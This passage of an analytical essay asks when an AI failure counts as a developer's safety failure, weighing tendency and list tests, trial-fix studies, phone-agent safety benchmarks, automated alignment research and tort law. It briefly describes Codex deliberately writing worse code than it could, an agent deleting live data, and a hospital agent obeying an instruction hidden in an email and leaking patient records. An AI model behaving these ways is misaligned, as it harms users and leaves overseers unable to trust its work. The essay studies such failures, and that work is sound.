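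Trials can only estimate these effects. If two sets of 10,000 runs produced 40 and 25 deletions, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{40+25}$, or 8, so a gap of 15 might well be due to chance.

The result also depends on what the other parties have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that an effect can vary with the other causes present, so one has to measure it against a stated background. If a deployer has already removed the agent's deletion rights, more training can't prevent any further deletions. But the model is still just as likely to issue the command, and it would be odd if one customer's care meant that the developer had no safety failure. To judge the developer, we should set $B$ to the conditions it ought to expect across its customers, including careless ones.

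### Unable or unwilling?

Suppose the agent also makes arithmetic mistakes in its reports, and £300 of training would prevent 80 per cent of them. By the calculation above, these mistakes are just as preventable by the developer as the deletions. Few people would call them safety failures, so the criterion must include something besides preventability.

Such a definition might draw on a distinction made by researchers on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They separate systems that can't do what people want from systems that can but don't. The second kind is often called unwilling, although the word needn't imply that the system has a will. The distinction matters to them partly because they expect a more capable model to make fewer mistakes from inability, but think it may do more damage if it uses its abilities for the wrong ends.

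In a 2018 essay on the meaning of "AI alignment", Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. He compared it to a human assistant who is doing his best but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. By this definition, an agent that wipes a live database, mistaking it for test data, is not misaligned. But it is difficult to establish what a model is trying to do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in the same year that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goals, because many combinations of goals and abilities would produce the same behaviour. An agent that wanted to keep the data but planned badly could act exactly like one that planned well and was indifferent to the data. Researchers need further assumptions or other evidence to tell them apart.

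*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, defines misalignment by what a model is able to do rather than what it is trying to do. It calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing a task that people want done but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. A model counts as capable if it does the task when someone words the prompt better, or after fine-tuning (further training on much less data than the original training used). It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. To be misaligned, the model must also be able to tell which result the user wants.

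The paper's example is code with subtle bugs. When Codex was asked to continue such code, it tended to write worse code than it could, even when the prompt asked for correct code. This makes sense for a model trained to predict text, since buggy code is often followed by more buggy code.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, later gave a simpler account in *What is the alignment problem?* A system is capable of a task if it could do the task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A failure to do the task is therefore a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Leike stresses that the two are hard to separate in practice, because showing misalignment requires proof that the system could have done what it didn't do. If a customer service representative doesn't answer a question, the caller can't easily tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer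 or was told not to give it.

Leike's definition counts more failures as alignment problems than Christiano's does. Suppose an agent tries to help but misreads the word "staging", which it would have read correctly if the user had added a comma. The agent is aligned in Christiano's sense because it was trying to help, but it has an alignment problem in Leike's sense because it did not do the task as well as it could. Many of the failures that developers can fix with little effort are of this kind.

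Whether a system has failed also depends on whose expectations define its function, and neither ability nor preventability can settle that. Leike's everyday examples of misalignment include a computer that restarts without saving a file and an advertisement that plays before a music video. A reader commented below the essay that these systems may be perfectly aligned with somebody else. The video company could remove the advertisement in an afternoon, but the advertisement does what the company wants.

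### The tendency test

The distinction between unable and unwilling suggests a way to separate safety failures from other failures that a developer can fix. Under this *tendency test*, a preventable failure is a safety failure if some effective and available intervention changes what the system tends to do without changing its abilities.

The developer could apply the test to the deletions by describing 500 projects to the original agent and the retrained one, and asking each to identify the live database and write commands that would tidy only the test data. If the original agent is right about 490 projects and the retrained one about 491, the extra training hardly changed what the agent can do. It changed how the agent behaves at work, so the deletions were safety failures. If the original agent is right about only 300, the training probably taught it to recognise live data, and the deletions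 were capability failures. The developer could test the mistakes in arithmetic the same way, using sums instead of projects.

The debate about Woodward's theory of causation offers a standard for judging whether this definition is circular. Critics accuse the theory of defining causation in terms of causation, because an intervention is a kind of cause. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that, to recognise an intervention on $X$, one needs to know about various other causes but not whether $X$ causes $Y$. A definition may rely on related concepts as long as it doesn't presuppose the answer it is supposed to give.

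The tendency test meets this standard if the evidence of ability is separate from the fix. The quiz about 500 projects is separate, because one can mark it without deciding whether the deletions were safety failures. If the success of a fix were itself proof that the ability was already there, every failure that training removes would count as a failure of tendency rather than ability. The Codex definition runs some risk of this because it accepts fine-tuning as evidence of ability, and no clear line separates fine-tuning that brings out an ability from fine-tuning that adds one. If 200 examples stop the deletions, the agent probably already knew how to avoid them, but if it takes 2 million, the agent may have learned something new, even though 2 million examples is still far less than the original training used.

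The test is circular and, more seriously, it sorts many cases wrongly. It counts rambling as a safety failure in a model that could write short answers, because training would correct the tendency, even though rambling is rarely dangerous. It also excludes failures that come purely from inability, however dangerous, such as the lorry's weak brakes.

Some obvious safety measures take an ability away. A deployer who removes an agent's deletion rights limits what the agent can do without changing the model's tendencies. A developer might also remove a model's knowledge of how to make a poison. Under the tendency test, helping a poisoner would still count as a safety failure if training could teach the model to refuse, because one suitable intervention is enough. But if removing the knowledge were the only effective fix, helping the poisoner would not count as a safety failure, which seems absurd.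 The tendency test identifies something closer to misalignment than to unsafety.

### The list test

A simpler option is the *list test*, under which a preventable failure is a safety failure if an effective intervention appears on a list of safety measures. The list might include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, asking for a person's approval before any irreversible command, limiting permissions, and monitoring what an agent does. A regulator could publish the list, auditors could check failures against it, and nobody would need to measure a model's latent abilities.

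The list test is circular if a safety measure is defined as one that prevents safety failures, and it then can't classify a case that people disagree about. A list of named techniques avoids the circularity, but most techniques serve many purposes. A person who approves each command will catch misspelt comments as well as deletions. The list would have to include "more training" to cover the deleted database, but more training would also prevent the mistakes in arithmetic, so those would count as safety failures too.

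One could describe the techniques more narrowly, for example as "training to avoid irreversible commands on live data". That gives the right answer for both the deletions and the arithmetic, but it works because the description names a hazard. The test isn't circular in this form, but its results still depend on the harm criterion, because whoever wrote the list used it to decide which failures are dangerous.

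Lists of interventions also go out of date. A failure that only a new technique can prevent won't count as a safety failure until someone adds that technique to the list, and each addition may reclassify failures in models that haven't changed. A developer that writes its own list has a reason to keep it short, because fewer of its failures will then count. A list can still be useful for an audit, where it may be worth accepting some wrong answers to get answers that two auditors can agree on.

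### A traffic jam without misalignment

Both tests need a judgement about harm to keep out trivial failures, and it seems better to make that judgement openly. A failure would then be a safety failure if it carried an unacceptable risk of harm, judged by what was knowable at the time, and it would be the developer's safety failure if the developer could also have prevented it in the sense defined above. One can assess the risk of a deletion without asking who could have stopped it, so this definition is not circular. It is still open to every dispute about which harms count and what to compare them with.

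On this account, misalignment is one way a safety failure can happen, and the tendency test helps to recognise it. An invented incident that alignment researchers have discussed shows why misalignment and safety failure should be distinguished. A navigation app diverts drivers away from accidents. One icy day there are seven collisions on the road out of a ski resort, and the app sends traffic onto a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app checks that no single collision diverts more than 400 vehicles an hour, but it has no instruction to add the seven diversions together, so it can divert up to 2,800. The county road has no phone reception, so the app cannot detect the jam and keeps sending cars into it. About 5,000 vehicles take that road in two hours, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

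Drivers did not want the jam, but it is hard to find anything misaligned. The app had no goal that conflicted with theirs, and each part did what its designers asked. The app also did not fail to use an ability it had, because it could not count the total. It was incompetent by the Codex definition, and the jam was not a safety failure by the tendency test.

The combined account classifies this case more sensibly, as a safety failure by the developer but not a case of misalignment. The risk of stranding people on a winter road was serious and knowable, and the company could have prevented the jam by limiting total diversions, probably with little effort. Calling it misalignment would lead engineers to look for a fault in the app's goal instead of adding a counter for diversions.

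## Do trial fixes reveal what kind of failure an AI system has?

The manipulability criterion depends on what an intervention would do to a failure, and the most direct test is to try the intervention. An engineer can rerun a failed task with one thing changed, such as the model or its instructions, and see whether the agent succeeds. If each kind of failure responded to a different change, these trial fixes would reveal which kind had occurred.

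### Matching failures to fixes

Jin and colleagues tested this idea on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that include factual questions, spreadsheet work and office procedures. They varied the model, the budget of time and text, the *skill* (a reusable set of written instructions) and the *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools).

Their main test used 748 failures by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, working without a skill. They labelled each failure by the earliest error that decided the outcome, and predicted which change would help:

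- For *procedural* failures, in which the agent broke a rule or skipped a step, they predicted that a skill would help.
- For *execution* failures, in which a tool call failed, the agent acted on the wrong item or the answer had the wrong format, they predicted that a harness with error feedback would help. It returns error messages to the model and allows up to three retries.
- For *capability* failures, in which the model lacked a fact, reasoned badly or declined to answer, they predicted that a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, would help.

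They fixed the labels and predictions before looking at any of the reruns, so the results could not influence either. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded after each change:

| Failure | Number | No change | Skill | Error feedback | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Execution | 428 | 4.3 | 18.4 | 33.5 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
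| Capability | 267 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 65.5 |

Jin and colleagues compared each predicted change with the average of the other three. The predicted change did better by 9.6 percentage points for execution failures and 64.5 for capability failures. For procedural failures the difference was only 3.8 points, which could be chance. The figure for execution failures looks small mainly because one of the alternatives, a stronger model, raises their average. Error feedback added 29 points compared with rerunning the task unchanged.

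Switching to the stronger model turned the most failures into successes, for every kind of failure. The researchers caution that this replaces the agent rather than repairing it. If one agent deletes a database and another would not have, the comparison helps a customer choose between them but doesn't explain what was wrong with the first. Among the changes that kept the original model, the predicted one worked best for both procedural and execution failures.

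The stronger model helps with every kind of failure, so its success is weak evidence about what went wrong. Suppose a failure is equally likely to be an execution failure or a capability failure. If the stronger model then succeeds, the chance that it was a capability failure rises from 50 per cent to only 65.5 / (65.5 + 48.2), or 58 per cent. If error feedback succeeds instead, the chance that it was an execution failure rises to 33.5 / (33.5 + 0.4), or 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because the 0.4 per cent represents a single rescued run.

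Error feedback also works better when the failure produces a visible error. In one set of questions that required searching, it fixed 24 per cent of the failures that had left a visible sign, such as a rejected command, and 1.5 per cent of the others. In an office-procedure task, an agent made a payment without meeting a precondition. There was no error message to feed back, but adding a skill with an instruction to make the missing check did help. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database by mistake has acted on the wrong item, which is an execution failure by the researchers' labels, but the command succeeds and returns no error.

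The labels are the weakest part of the study. All the capability failures came from a single benchmark of short factual questions, SimpleQA, so the result may not apply to failures of reasoning. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 labels and confirmed 156. Allowing for such errors reduces the gain for capability failures from 64.5 points to 34.8, though the gain for execution failures hardly changes. In about 60 per cent of comparisons, no single change led to success, so trial fixes left most failures undiagnosed.

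Even the capability failures had more than one remedy. The small model answered only 15 of 300 SimpleQA questions correctly and got 263 wrong. When the researchers gave it passages from web pages cited as sources for the answers, it got 72 per cent right, with no change to the model. In another test, they told it to answer only if it recalled the fact, and otherwise to say it didn't know and suggest a search. Wrong answers fell from 263 to 45, but correct answers also fell, from 15 to 6.

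Whether these were capability failures therefore depends on how one describes them. The model mostly couldn't give the right answer, but it could avoid giving a wrong one. The tendency test checks whether a fix changes what a system tends to do without changing its abilities. By that test, not knowing the answer is a capability failure, but guessing is not. Guessing is what creates the danger when, for example, a nurse asks a chatbot about a dose.

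### From cure to cause

Aspirin relieves headaches and vitamin C cures scurvy, but only scurvy comes from lacking the thing that cures it. Someone who saw only the cures could not tell the two cases apart. The difference appears when healthy people go without them, because they eventually get scurvy but don't get headaches from the lack of aspirin.

A defender of Woodward's theory of causation could correctly reply that not taking an aspirin is one cause of a headache that lasts all afternoon, because taking one would have ended it. This explains why the headache continued, but not why it began.

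Removing an agent's deletion rights stops every deletion without showing why the agent tried to delete live data. If more training reduces deletions from 40 to 8, it may have supplied knowledge the agent lacked, or it may have taught the agent to check everything twice, which would compensate for a fault that is still there. An engineer needs to know which, because a remaining fault may cause other failures that the training doesn't cover.

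In one case from Jin and colleagues' study, a successful fix could suggest the wrong cause of failure. An 18-word skill instructing the small model to be brief raised its score on a reading test from 10.7 to 76.9 per cent. The skill corrected the format of the model's answers, though the gain could be mistaken for better comprehension. Without the skill, 96 per cent of the model's responses already contained a correct answer, but it wrote full sentences where the scoring required a short phrase. In a harness that already enforced the format through error feedback, the same skill added only 2.2 points.

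Several controls make it safer to infer the cause of a failure from the fix that worked. The simplest is to rerun the task with nothing changed, because agents often succeed on a second attempt anyway. Of the procedural failures, 9.4 per cent succeeded in an unchanged rerun, nearly half the share that succeeded with a skill (20.8 per cent).

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) adds something like a placebo. Hu, Potetz and colleagues study models that process images as well as text, and break each task into steps that depend on one another. To put photographs of a scene in order, for example, a model may first have to work out where the camera was. For each step, they give the model the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and see how this affects the final result.

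Across 12 models, supplying the correct answers to earlier steps removed 54 per cent of the errors on tasks that the researchers class as cognitive. Much of what looked like poor reasoning therefore came from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the image. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75 per cent of the errors remained, which suggests that the models were weak at those tasks themselves.

Wrong answers to the earlier steps, given as hints, improved performance on the cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models. A hint can evidently help by showing a model which steps to consider, even if its content is false. An experimenter who compared correct hints only with no hints would miss this effect and attribute all of the improvement to the hints' content.

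Hu and colleagues also measure separately whether a step is enough to rescue a failure and whether success depends on it. In simplified form, their scores are

$$S=\frac{\text{success with the step supplied}-\text{success without help}}{1-\text{success without help}}$$

$$N=\frac{\text{success with every step supplied}-\text{success with this step withheld}}{\text{success with every step supplied}}$$

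In one task, supplying a single step raised accuracy from 27 to 65 per cent, so $S$ is the gain of 0.38 divided by the original failure rate of 0.73, or 0.52. The hardest step for models was rarely the one with the highest $S$, so fixing the weakest component is often not the best way to fix the whole system. In medicine, aspirin would have a high $S$ for headaches but an $N$ of about zero, since people who are well lose nothing by not taking it. Vitamin C would have a high $S$ and a high $N$ for scurvy.

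These methods can test only the causes that somebody thought to include. If the researchers leave a step out of their plan of the task, its effects will look like a weakness in a later step.

A developer could use the same controls on the database agent. It would rerun the agent unchanged, and train a second copy for just as long on examples that have nothing to do with live data. If only the relevant training reduces deletions, its content matters. The developer could then train a third copy with everything except the examples about live data. If deletions return, those examples were necessary as well as helpful. These comparisons would rule out several wrong explanations of why the training worked, but they wouldn't show how the agent came to delete live data.

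### Harmless because helpless

A fix can also reduce failures by making a system less able to do anything. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* shows why experimenters need to record what an agent does when it avoids the harmful action. The paper collects 700 moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese phone apps, all chosen because the next action matters for safety. In one example, a user asks for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, subscribing is unsafe, and tapping somewhere irrelevant is neither.

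The researchers tested eight agents and analysed the 684 moments that they could score automatically. The results for two of the agents, in per cent, were:

| What safety required | Gemini 3.1 Pro: safe | Unsafe | Neither | AutoGLM 9B: safe | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful instruction | 78 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 33 | 51 |
| Asking the user first | 69 | 9 | 22 | 37 | 0 | 63 |
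| Doing no more than the user asked | 33 | 15 | 52 | 11 | 1 | 88 |
| Avoiding a deceptive screen | 65 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refusing an unnecessary permission | 58 | 22 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| All moments | 62 | 10 | 28 | 19 | 10 | 71 |

If every harmless action counted as safe, AutoGLM would score 90.5 per cent and Gemini 89.6 per cent, even though AutoGLM took the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini did.

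The researchers also removed the screenshots from five agents on a subset of 200 moments. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate of doing neither rose from 35 to 77 per cent. This fix prevents 68 per cent of unsafe actions and requires almost no resources, so it would easily meet the formal criterion for preventability with a threshold of 50 per cent. The criterion therefore also needs to require that the system can still do its job.

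A fairer measure of safe choice is the share of safe actions among those that were either safe or unsafe. This was 88 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 per cent for MobileAgent 3.5, although the two scored nearly the same on ordinary phone tasks. Across the eight agents, scores on ordinary tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) but only weakly with choosing the safe one (0.24). Eight agents are too few to establish how weak the second correlation is, but the results show that an agent can be good at ordinary tasks and still often choose unsafe actions.

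In every kind of situation except refusal, most failures were cases where the agent took neither the safe nor the unsafe action. The researchers attribute this to those screens being harder to read and operate. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. When an agent should have stopped in response to a harmful instruction, any readable continuation counted as unsafe. In many other situations, it had to hit a particular target before its action counted as either safe or unsafe. An agent with equally poor judgement in both situations would therefore look reckless when it should have refused and incapable when it had to hit a target.

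### When a fix spoils good runs

Developers may be able to predict a failure but not prevent it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

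On questions that required combining facts from several documents, even the best version of this intervention cut one agent's success rate from 64 per cent to about 38. Another agent's rate stayed at 70 per cent. A third agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time without intervention, 51 per cent with the critic, and 49 per cent with equally frequent random interruptions. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were on course to succeed.

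Better predictions would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that success rates would have risen by just 4 to 8 points if the software had intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed. The gain was small because the agents seldom recovered even when the interruption was justified.

The researchers derive a simple condition for when such a fix does more good than harm. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the fix, $r$ the share of those failing runs that the fix rescues, and $d$ the share of good runs that it spoils. The fix turns a fraction $pr$ of all runs from failure to success, and a fraction $(1-p)d$ from success to failure, so

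$$\text{change in success rate}=pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive when $pr>d-pd$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d)>d$, and therefore

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89 per cent of the time. The fix turned about 12 per cent of the failing runs into successes and about 56 per cent of the successful runs into failures. A fix with these rates helps if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82 per cent, of the time, so it should help this agent. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. The fix caused failures at nearly five times the rate at which it corrected them, but it still helped because there were about eight times as many failing runs as successful ones.

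When $p$, $r$ and $d$ all come from the same runs, the condition is arithmetic and can't be wrong. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies figures from a pilot to later runs. In the pilot, the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each pass, so the estimate of $d$ was rough. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against using a pilot on one kind of task to predict results on another.

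In Jin and colleagues' data, whether error feedback helped overall depended on the initial failure rate. On a mathematics benchmark, feedback turned 11.8 per cent of failures into successes and 17.7 per cent of successes into failures. On questions that required searching, the figures were 7.3 and 11.1 per cent. At either pair of rates, feedback raises overall success only if agents initially fail more than about 60 per cent of the tasks. The agents had failed 58 per cent of the mathematics problems, where feedback lowered their success rate by 0.5 points, and 73 per cent of the search questions, where it raised the rate by 2.4 points.

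For rare failures the condition is very demanding. The invented database agent fails in 40 of 10,000 runs. A monitor that prevented 90 per cent of the deletions would rescue 36 runs, so it would have to spoil fewer than 36 of the other 9,960. This treats an unnecessary interruption as being just as bad as a deleted database, which is unreasonable. If a deletion costs $L$ and a spoiled run costs $c$, the condition becomes

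$$p>\frac{dc}{rL+dc}$$

If a deletion is 100 times as bad as a spoiled run, the monitor could spoil almost 3,600 good runs and still be worth using.

A failure can therefore be highly predictable even if the available fixes can't prevent it. In the household pilot, the net gain of 4.5 points amounts to preventing only about 5 per cent of the failures, below the 50 per cent threshold. Similarly, the genetic pattern of PKU helped predict who would develop it before anyone knew of the diet.

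### Medical diagnoses for AI

If trial fixes are imperfect guides, developers might do better to diagnose the fault before choosing a treatment, as doctors do. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a discipline based on this approach. Jeong, a doctor and AI researcher, divides an AI system into a *core*, the model's trained parameters, and the *shells* around it, which include its hardware, instructions and environment. Treatments range from changing a prompt to editing particular parameters to retraining the whole model. Jeong compares retraining to chemotherapy, because it affects everything, and redesigning the model to surgery.

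A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), sets out a standard form for case reports and applies it to 20 cases in five categories. Two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions lead it to answer even when unsure. Jeong would diagnose them differently, and would treat the first by changing the core and the second by changing the instructions. If the fault lies in the core, Jeong considers a change of instructions "palliative at best".

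Jeong classifies disorders by mechanism, rather than by whichever treatment works, and expects the right treatment to follow. In principle, this avoids inferring a disorder's cause from whatever relieves its symptoms. But it requires finding where a disorder originates without relying on how it responds to treatment, and often there may be no single origin. In Jeong's simulated economy, agents based on the Mistral model survived 95 per cent of the time when their instructions cast them as citizens, but 15 per cent when they were merchants. Changing the role had almost no effect on another model, Claude Haiku. Mistral's failures as a merchant therefore depended on both the model and the role, much as PKU depends on both genes and diet.

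The evidence for the scheme is thin. Eight of the 20 cases are observations of agents in use, eight come from laboratory work and four from published sources. Only one reaches the level of evidence that Jeong reserves for controlled experiments, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. In that case, added instructions overrode a model's usual cooperative behaviour, with a strong effect in a game of trust and a weak one in chess. This is good evidence that instructions can produce the behaviour, since the experimenters introduced the suspected cause themselves. It doesn't show that the five categories are the right ones, or that they help anyone choose a treatment. Jeong describes the classification as a working hypothesis and the plan for treatment as "entirely theoretical".

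Case reports can still be valuable at an early stage. Jeong points out that doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of them. But people tend to report striking cases, so 20 reports cannot show how common a disorder is, and an average of four cases per category would make it hard to compare treatments.

A proper test would have assessors diagnose each case first, then try both a change of instructions and retraining on every case, even when the diagnosis recommends only one. Jin and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design. In that experiment, a written procedure did not clearly outperform the average of the alternatives for procedural failures, even though it seems the obvious remedy for an agent that skips steps.

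Even a correct diagnosis might not identify the best treatment. The special diet for PKU would be only palliative by Jeong's standard, yet it prevents the damage the disease causes.

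## What about failures that developers cannot fix, or that others could fix better?

Developers can classify a failure by trying fixes only if they have a fix to try. The simplest form of the manipulability criterion counts a failure as a safety failure if the developer could have prevented it. This works badly when nobody knows a fix, when the developer never looked for one, or when the only sure fix is to withhold the system. It is also awkward when the deployer or the user has a better remedy than the developer.

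### Failures with no known fix

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, a hospital's AI agent obeys it and sends out patients' records, and nobody knows of a change to the model that would even halve the rate of such leaks. Under the simple criterion, this leak isn't a safety failure, however many patients it exposes. If researchers then discover an effective training method, an identical leak a month later would count as a safety failure. Cooper's account of disease has the same problem with incurable conditions.

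One reply is to judge the developer by the last moment at which it could have acted, as the full version of the criterion does. Monday's discovery then doesn't change how earlier leaks are classified, but two identical leaks are still classified differently because they happened on different dates. A defender could instead count any fix that is possible in principle, but this would exclude very little, as Smith objected about genetic disease.

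The combined account used to classify the traffic jam avoids both problems. The leak carries an unacceptable and knowable risk of harm, so it is a safety failure on both dates. The discovery changes only whether the failure is the *developer's*, which is reasonable.

Such discoveries may come quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in data.

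For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of published methods, propose a way to train a small open-weight model, and write up the method before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

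The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. Where the score is the share of good responses, this is the same as the proportion of failures prevented. If the failure rate is $f_0$ before training and $f_1$ afterwards, the scores are $1-f_0$ and $1-f_1$, so the fraction closed is

$$\frac{(1-f_1)-(1-f_0)}{1-(1-f_0)}=\frac{f_0-f_1}{f_0}$$

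They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and hosted the research, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the kind of failure. Under the 50 per cent threshold from the database example, the kind with the 26 per cent result would still not count as preventable. For all ten kinds, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

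Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven kinds of failure that people worked on, the agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But the agents were cheap. Running five of them for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, or roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the processors or the models that checked their work.

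Most of these failures could be fixed before the study. The agents mostly refined published methods, and 98 per cent of their proposals on sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers. Only five months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias. So the August study is better evidence that fixes are becoming quick and cheap to find than that developers can now fix failures they previously couldn't. But whether an intervention is available depends partly on how long it takes and how much it costs. By the simple criterion, several kinds of failure in a neglected model could therefore become safety failures within a weekend.

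The same may soon be true of larger models. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Both figures come from the auditing tool that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, so its result is probably inflated.

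Fixes will probably come much more slowly for failures that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise, and that some failures may appear only during work lasting several days. A failure might also count as preventable because of a fix that doesn't work. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

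### Is withholding the system a fix?

A developer can prevent every failure of a system by not releasing it. If that counts as an intervention, every failure of a released system was preventable, so the criterion excludes none of them. If only interventions below a certain cost counted, withholding release would be ruled out for some developers but not others. A large company loses a lot of money by withholding a model, but a hobbyist may lose none, so the same failure would count as a safety failure only for the hobbyist.

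The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). A patient had won damages under state law for injuries from a generic drug, but federal law did not allow the manufacturer to change the drug's composition or its label. The manufacturer argued that it could not obey both laws. An appeals court ruled that it could, by no longer selling the drug. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases* reports that the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company trying to obey both laws need not "cease acting altogether". According to InsureReinsure, a law blog, the Court reasoned that a company can almost always leave the market, so if leaving counted as a way to comply, most or all of the Court's earlier findings that compliance was impossible would have been wrong.

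*Bartlett* concerned conflicts between federal and state law, not what makes a product unsafe. Its reasoning still applies here, because an option that is always available cannot distinguish one case from another.

That explains why someone would want to exclude non-release, but we also need a principle for excluding it. We can get one from the question the criterion is meant to answer. People who ask what kind of failure a deletion was assume that the agent is in use, and want to know what could have gone differently. The release is a background condition, like the existence of the road in Collingwood's car accident. The council could have prevented the skid by closing the road, but knowing this doesn't help the driver, the surveyor or the manufacturer prevent skids. On this principle, an intervention must leave the system able to do the job people use it for. The same requirement ruled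 out making phone agents safer by removing their screenshots.

The principle has borderline cases because withholding is a matter of degree. Removing a coding agent's deletion rights takes away one function, while confining it to test projects takes away most of its uses. Whether the agent can still do its job depends on what its customers wanted it for.

A more serious worry is that the principle excuses the worst developers, who release something so dangerous that nobody should use it and so poorly understood that nobody can repair it. American product liability law has dealt with this problem. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, generally requires an injured person to show that a better design was possible. It makes an exception for very dangerous products with very little usefulness, such as an exploding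 novelty cigar. The manufacturer is liable even though no redesign could make the cigar both safe and explosive.

For AI, one could fault the release itself if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit even after every available fix. The invented database agent successfully tidies the test data in 9,960 of 10,000 runs and permanently destroys live data in 10, so releasing it is worthwhile unless losing a database is more than 996 times as bad as leaving the test data untidied. A regulator could reasonably demand a much wider margin if the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.

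### Fixes that a developer should have had

A developer that neglects safety has few fixes available, so the full version of the criterion also counts fixes that a reasonable developer would have known about. Automated research makes this addition more important, because agents may find a fix in two days, but only after somebody has built a benchmark.

Law and economics offer at least three ways to decide what a developer could reasonably have had.

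Under the *Restatement*, a product's design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. This can be true even if the manufacturer never built or considered the alternative. Courts weigh the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness against the injuries it would have prevented.

British safety law is stricter. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", so engineers speak of reducing risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate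 to the risk. The employer has to prove that it is, so failing to investigate gains it nothing.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to charge the costs of an accident to the party that could avoid them most cheaply, the *cheapest cost avoider*, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution.

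The invented costs from the database example show how these tests can disagree. The table adds the cost of one change to the value of the databases permanently lost in 10,000 runs, assuming as before that a quarter of deletions are permanent:

| Value of one database | No change | More training (developer) | Clearer instructions (user) | No deletion rights (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £200 | £340 | £225 | £400 |
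| £30 | £300 | £360 | £287.50 | £400 |
| £48 | £480 | £396 | £400 | £400 |
| £1,000 | £10,000 | £2,300 | £6,350 | £400 |

Suppose more training costs £300 and saves eight databases. If each database is worth £30, the training saves £240, and an American court that weighed these figures would probably not call the agent defective without that training. A British court might well still expect the developer to do the training, because £300 isn't grossly disproportionate to £240. The cheapest cost avoider is the user, because clearer instructions produce the lowest total cost. If each database is worth £1,000, a developer that skips the training fails both the American and the British tests, but the cheapest cost avoider is the deployer.

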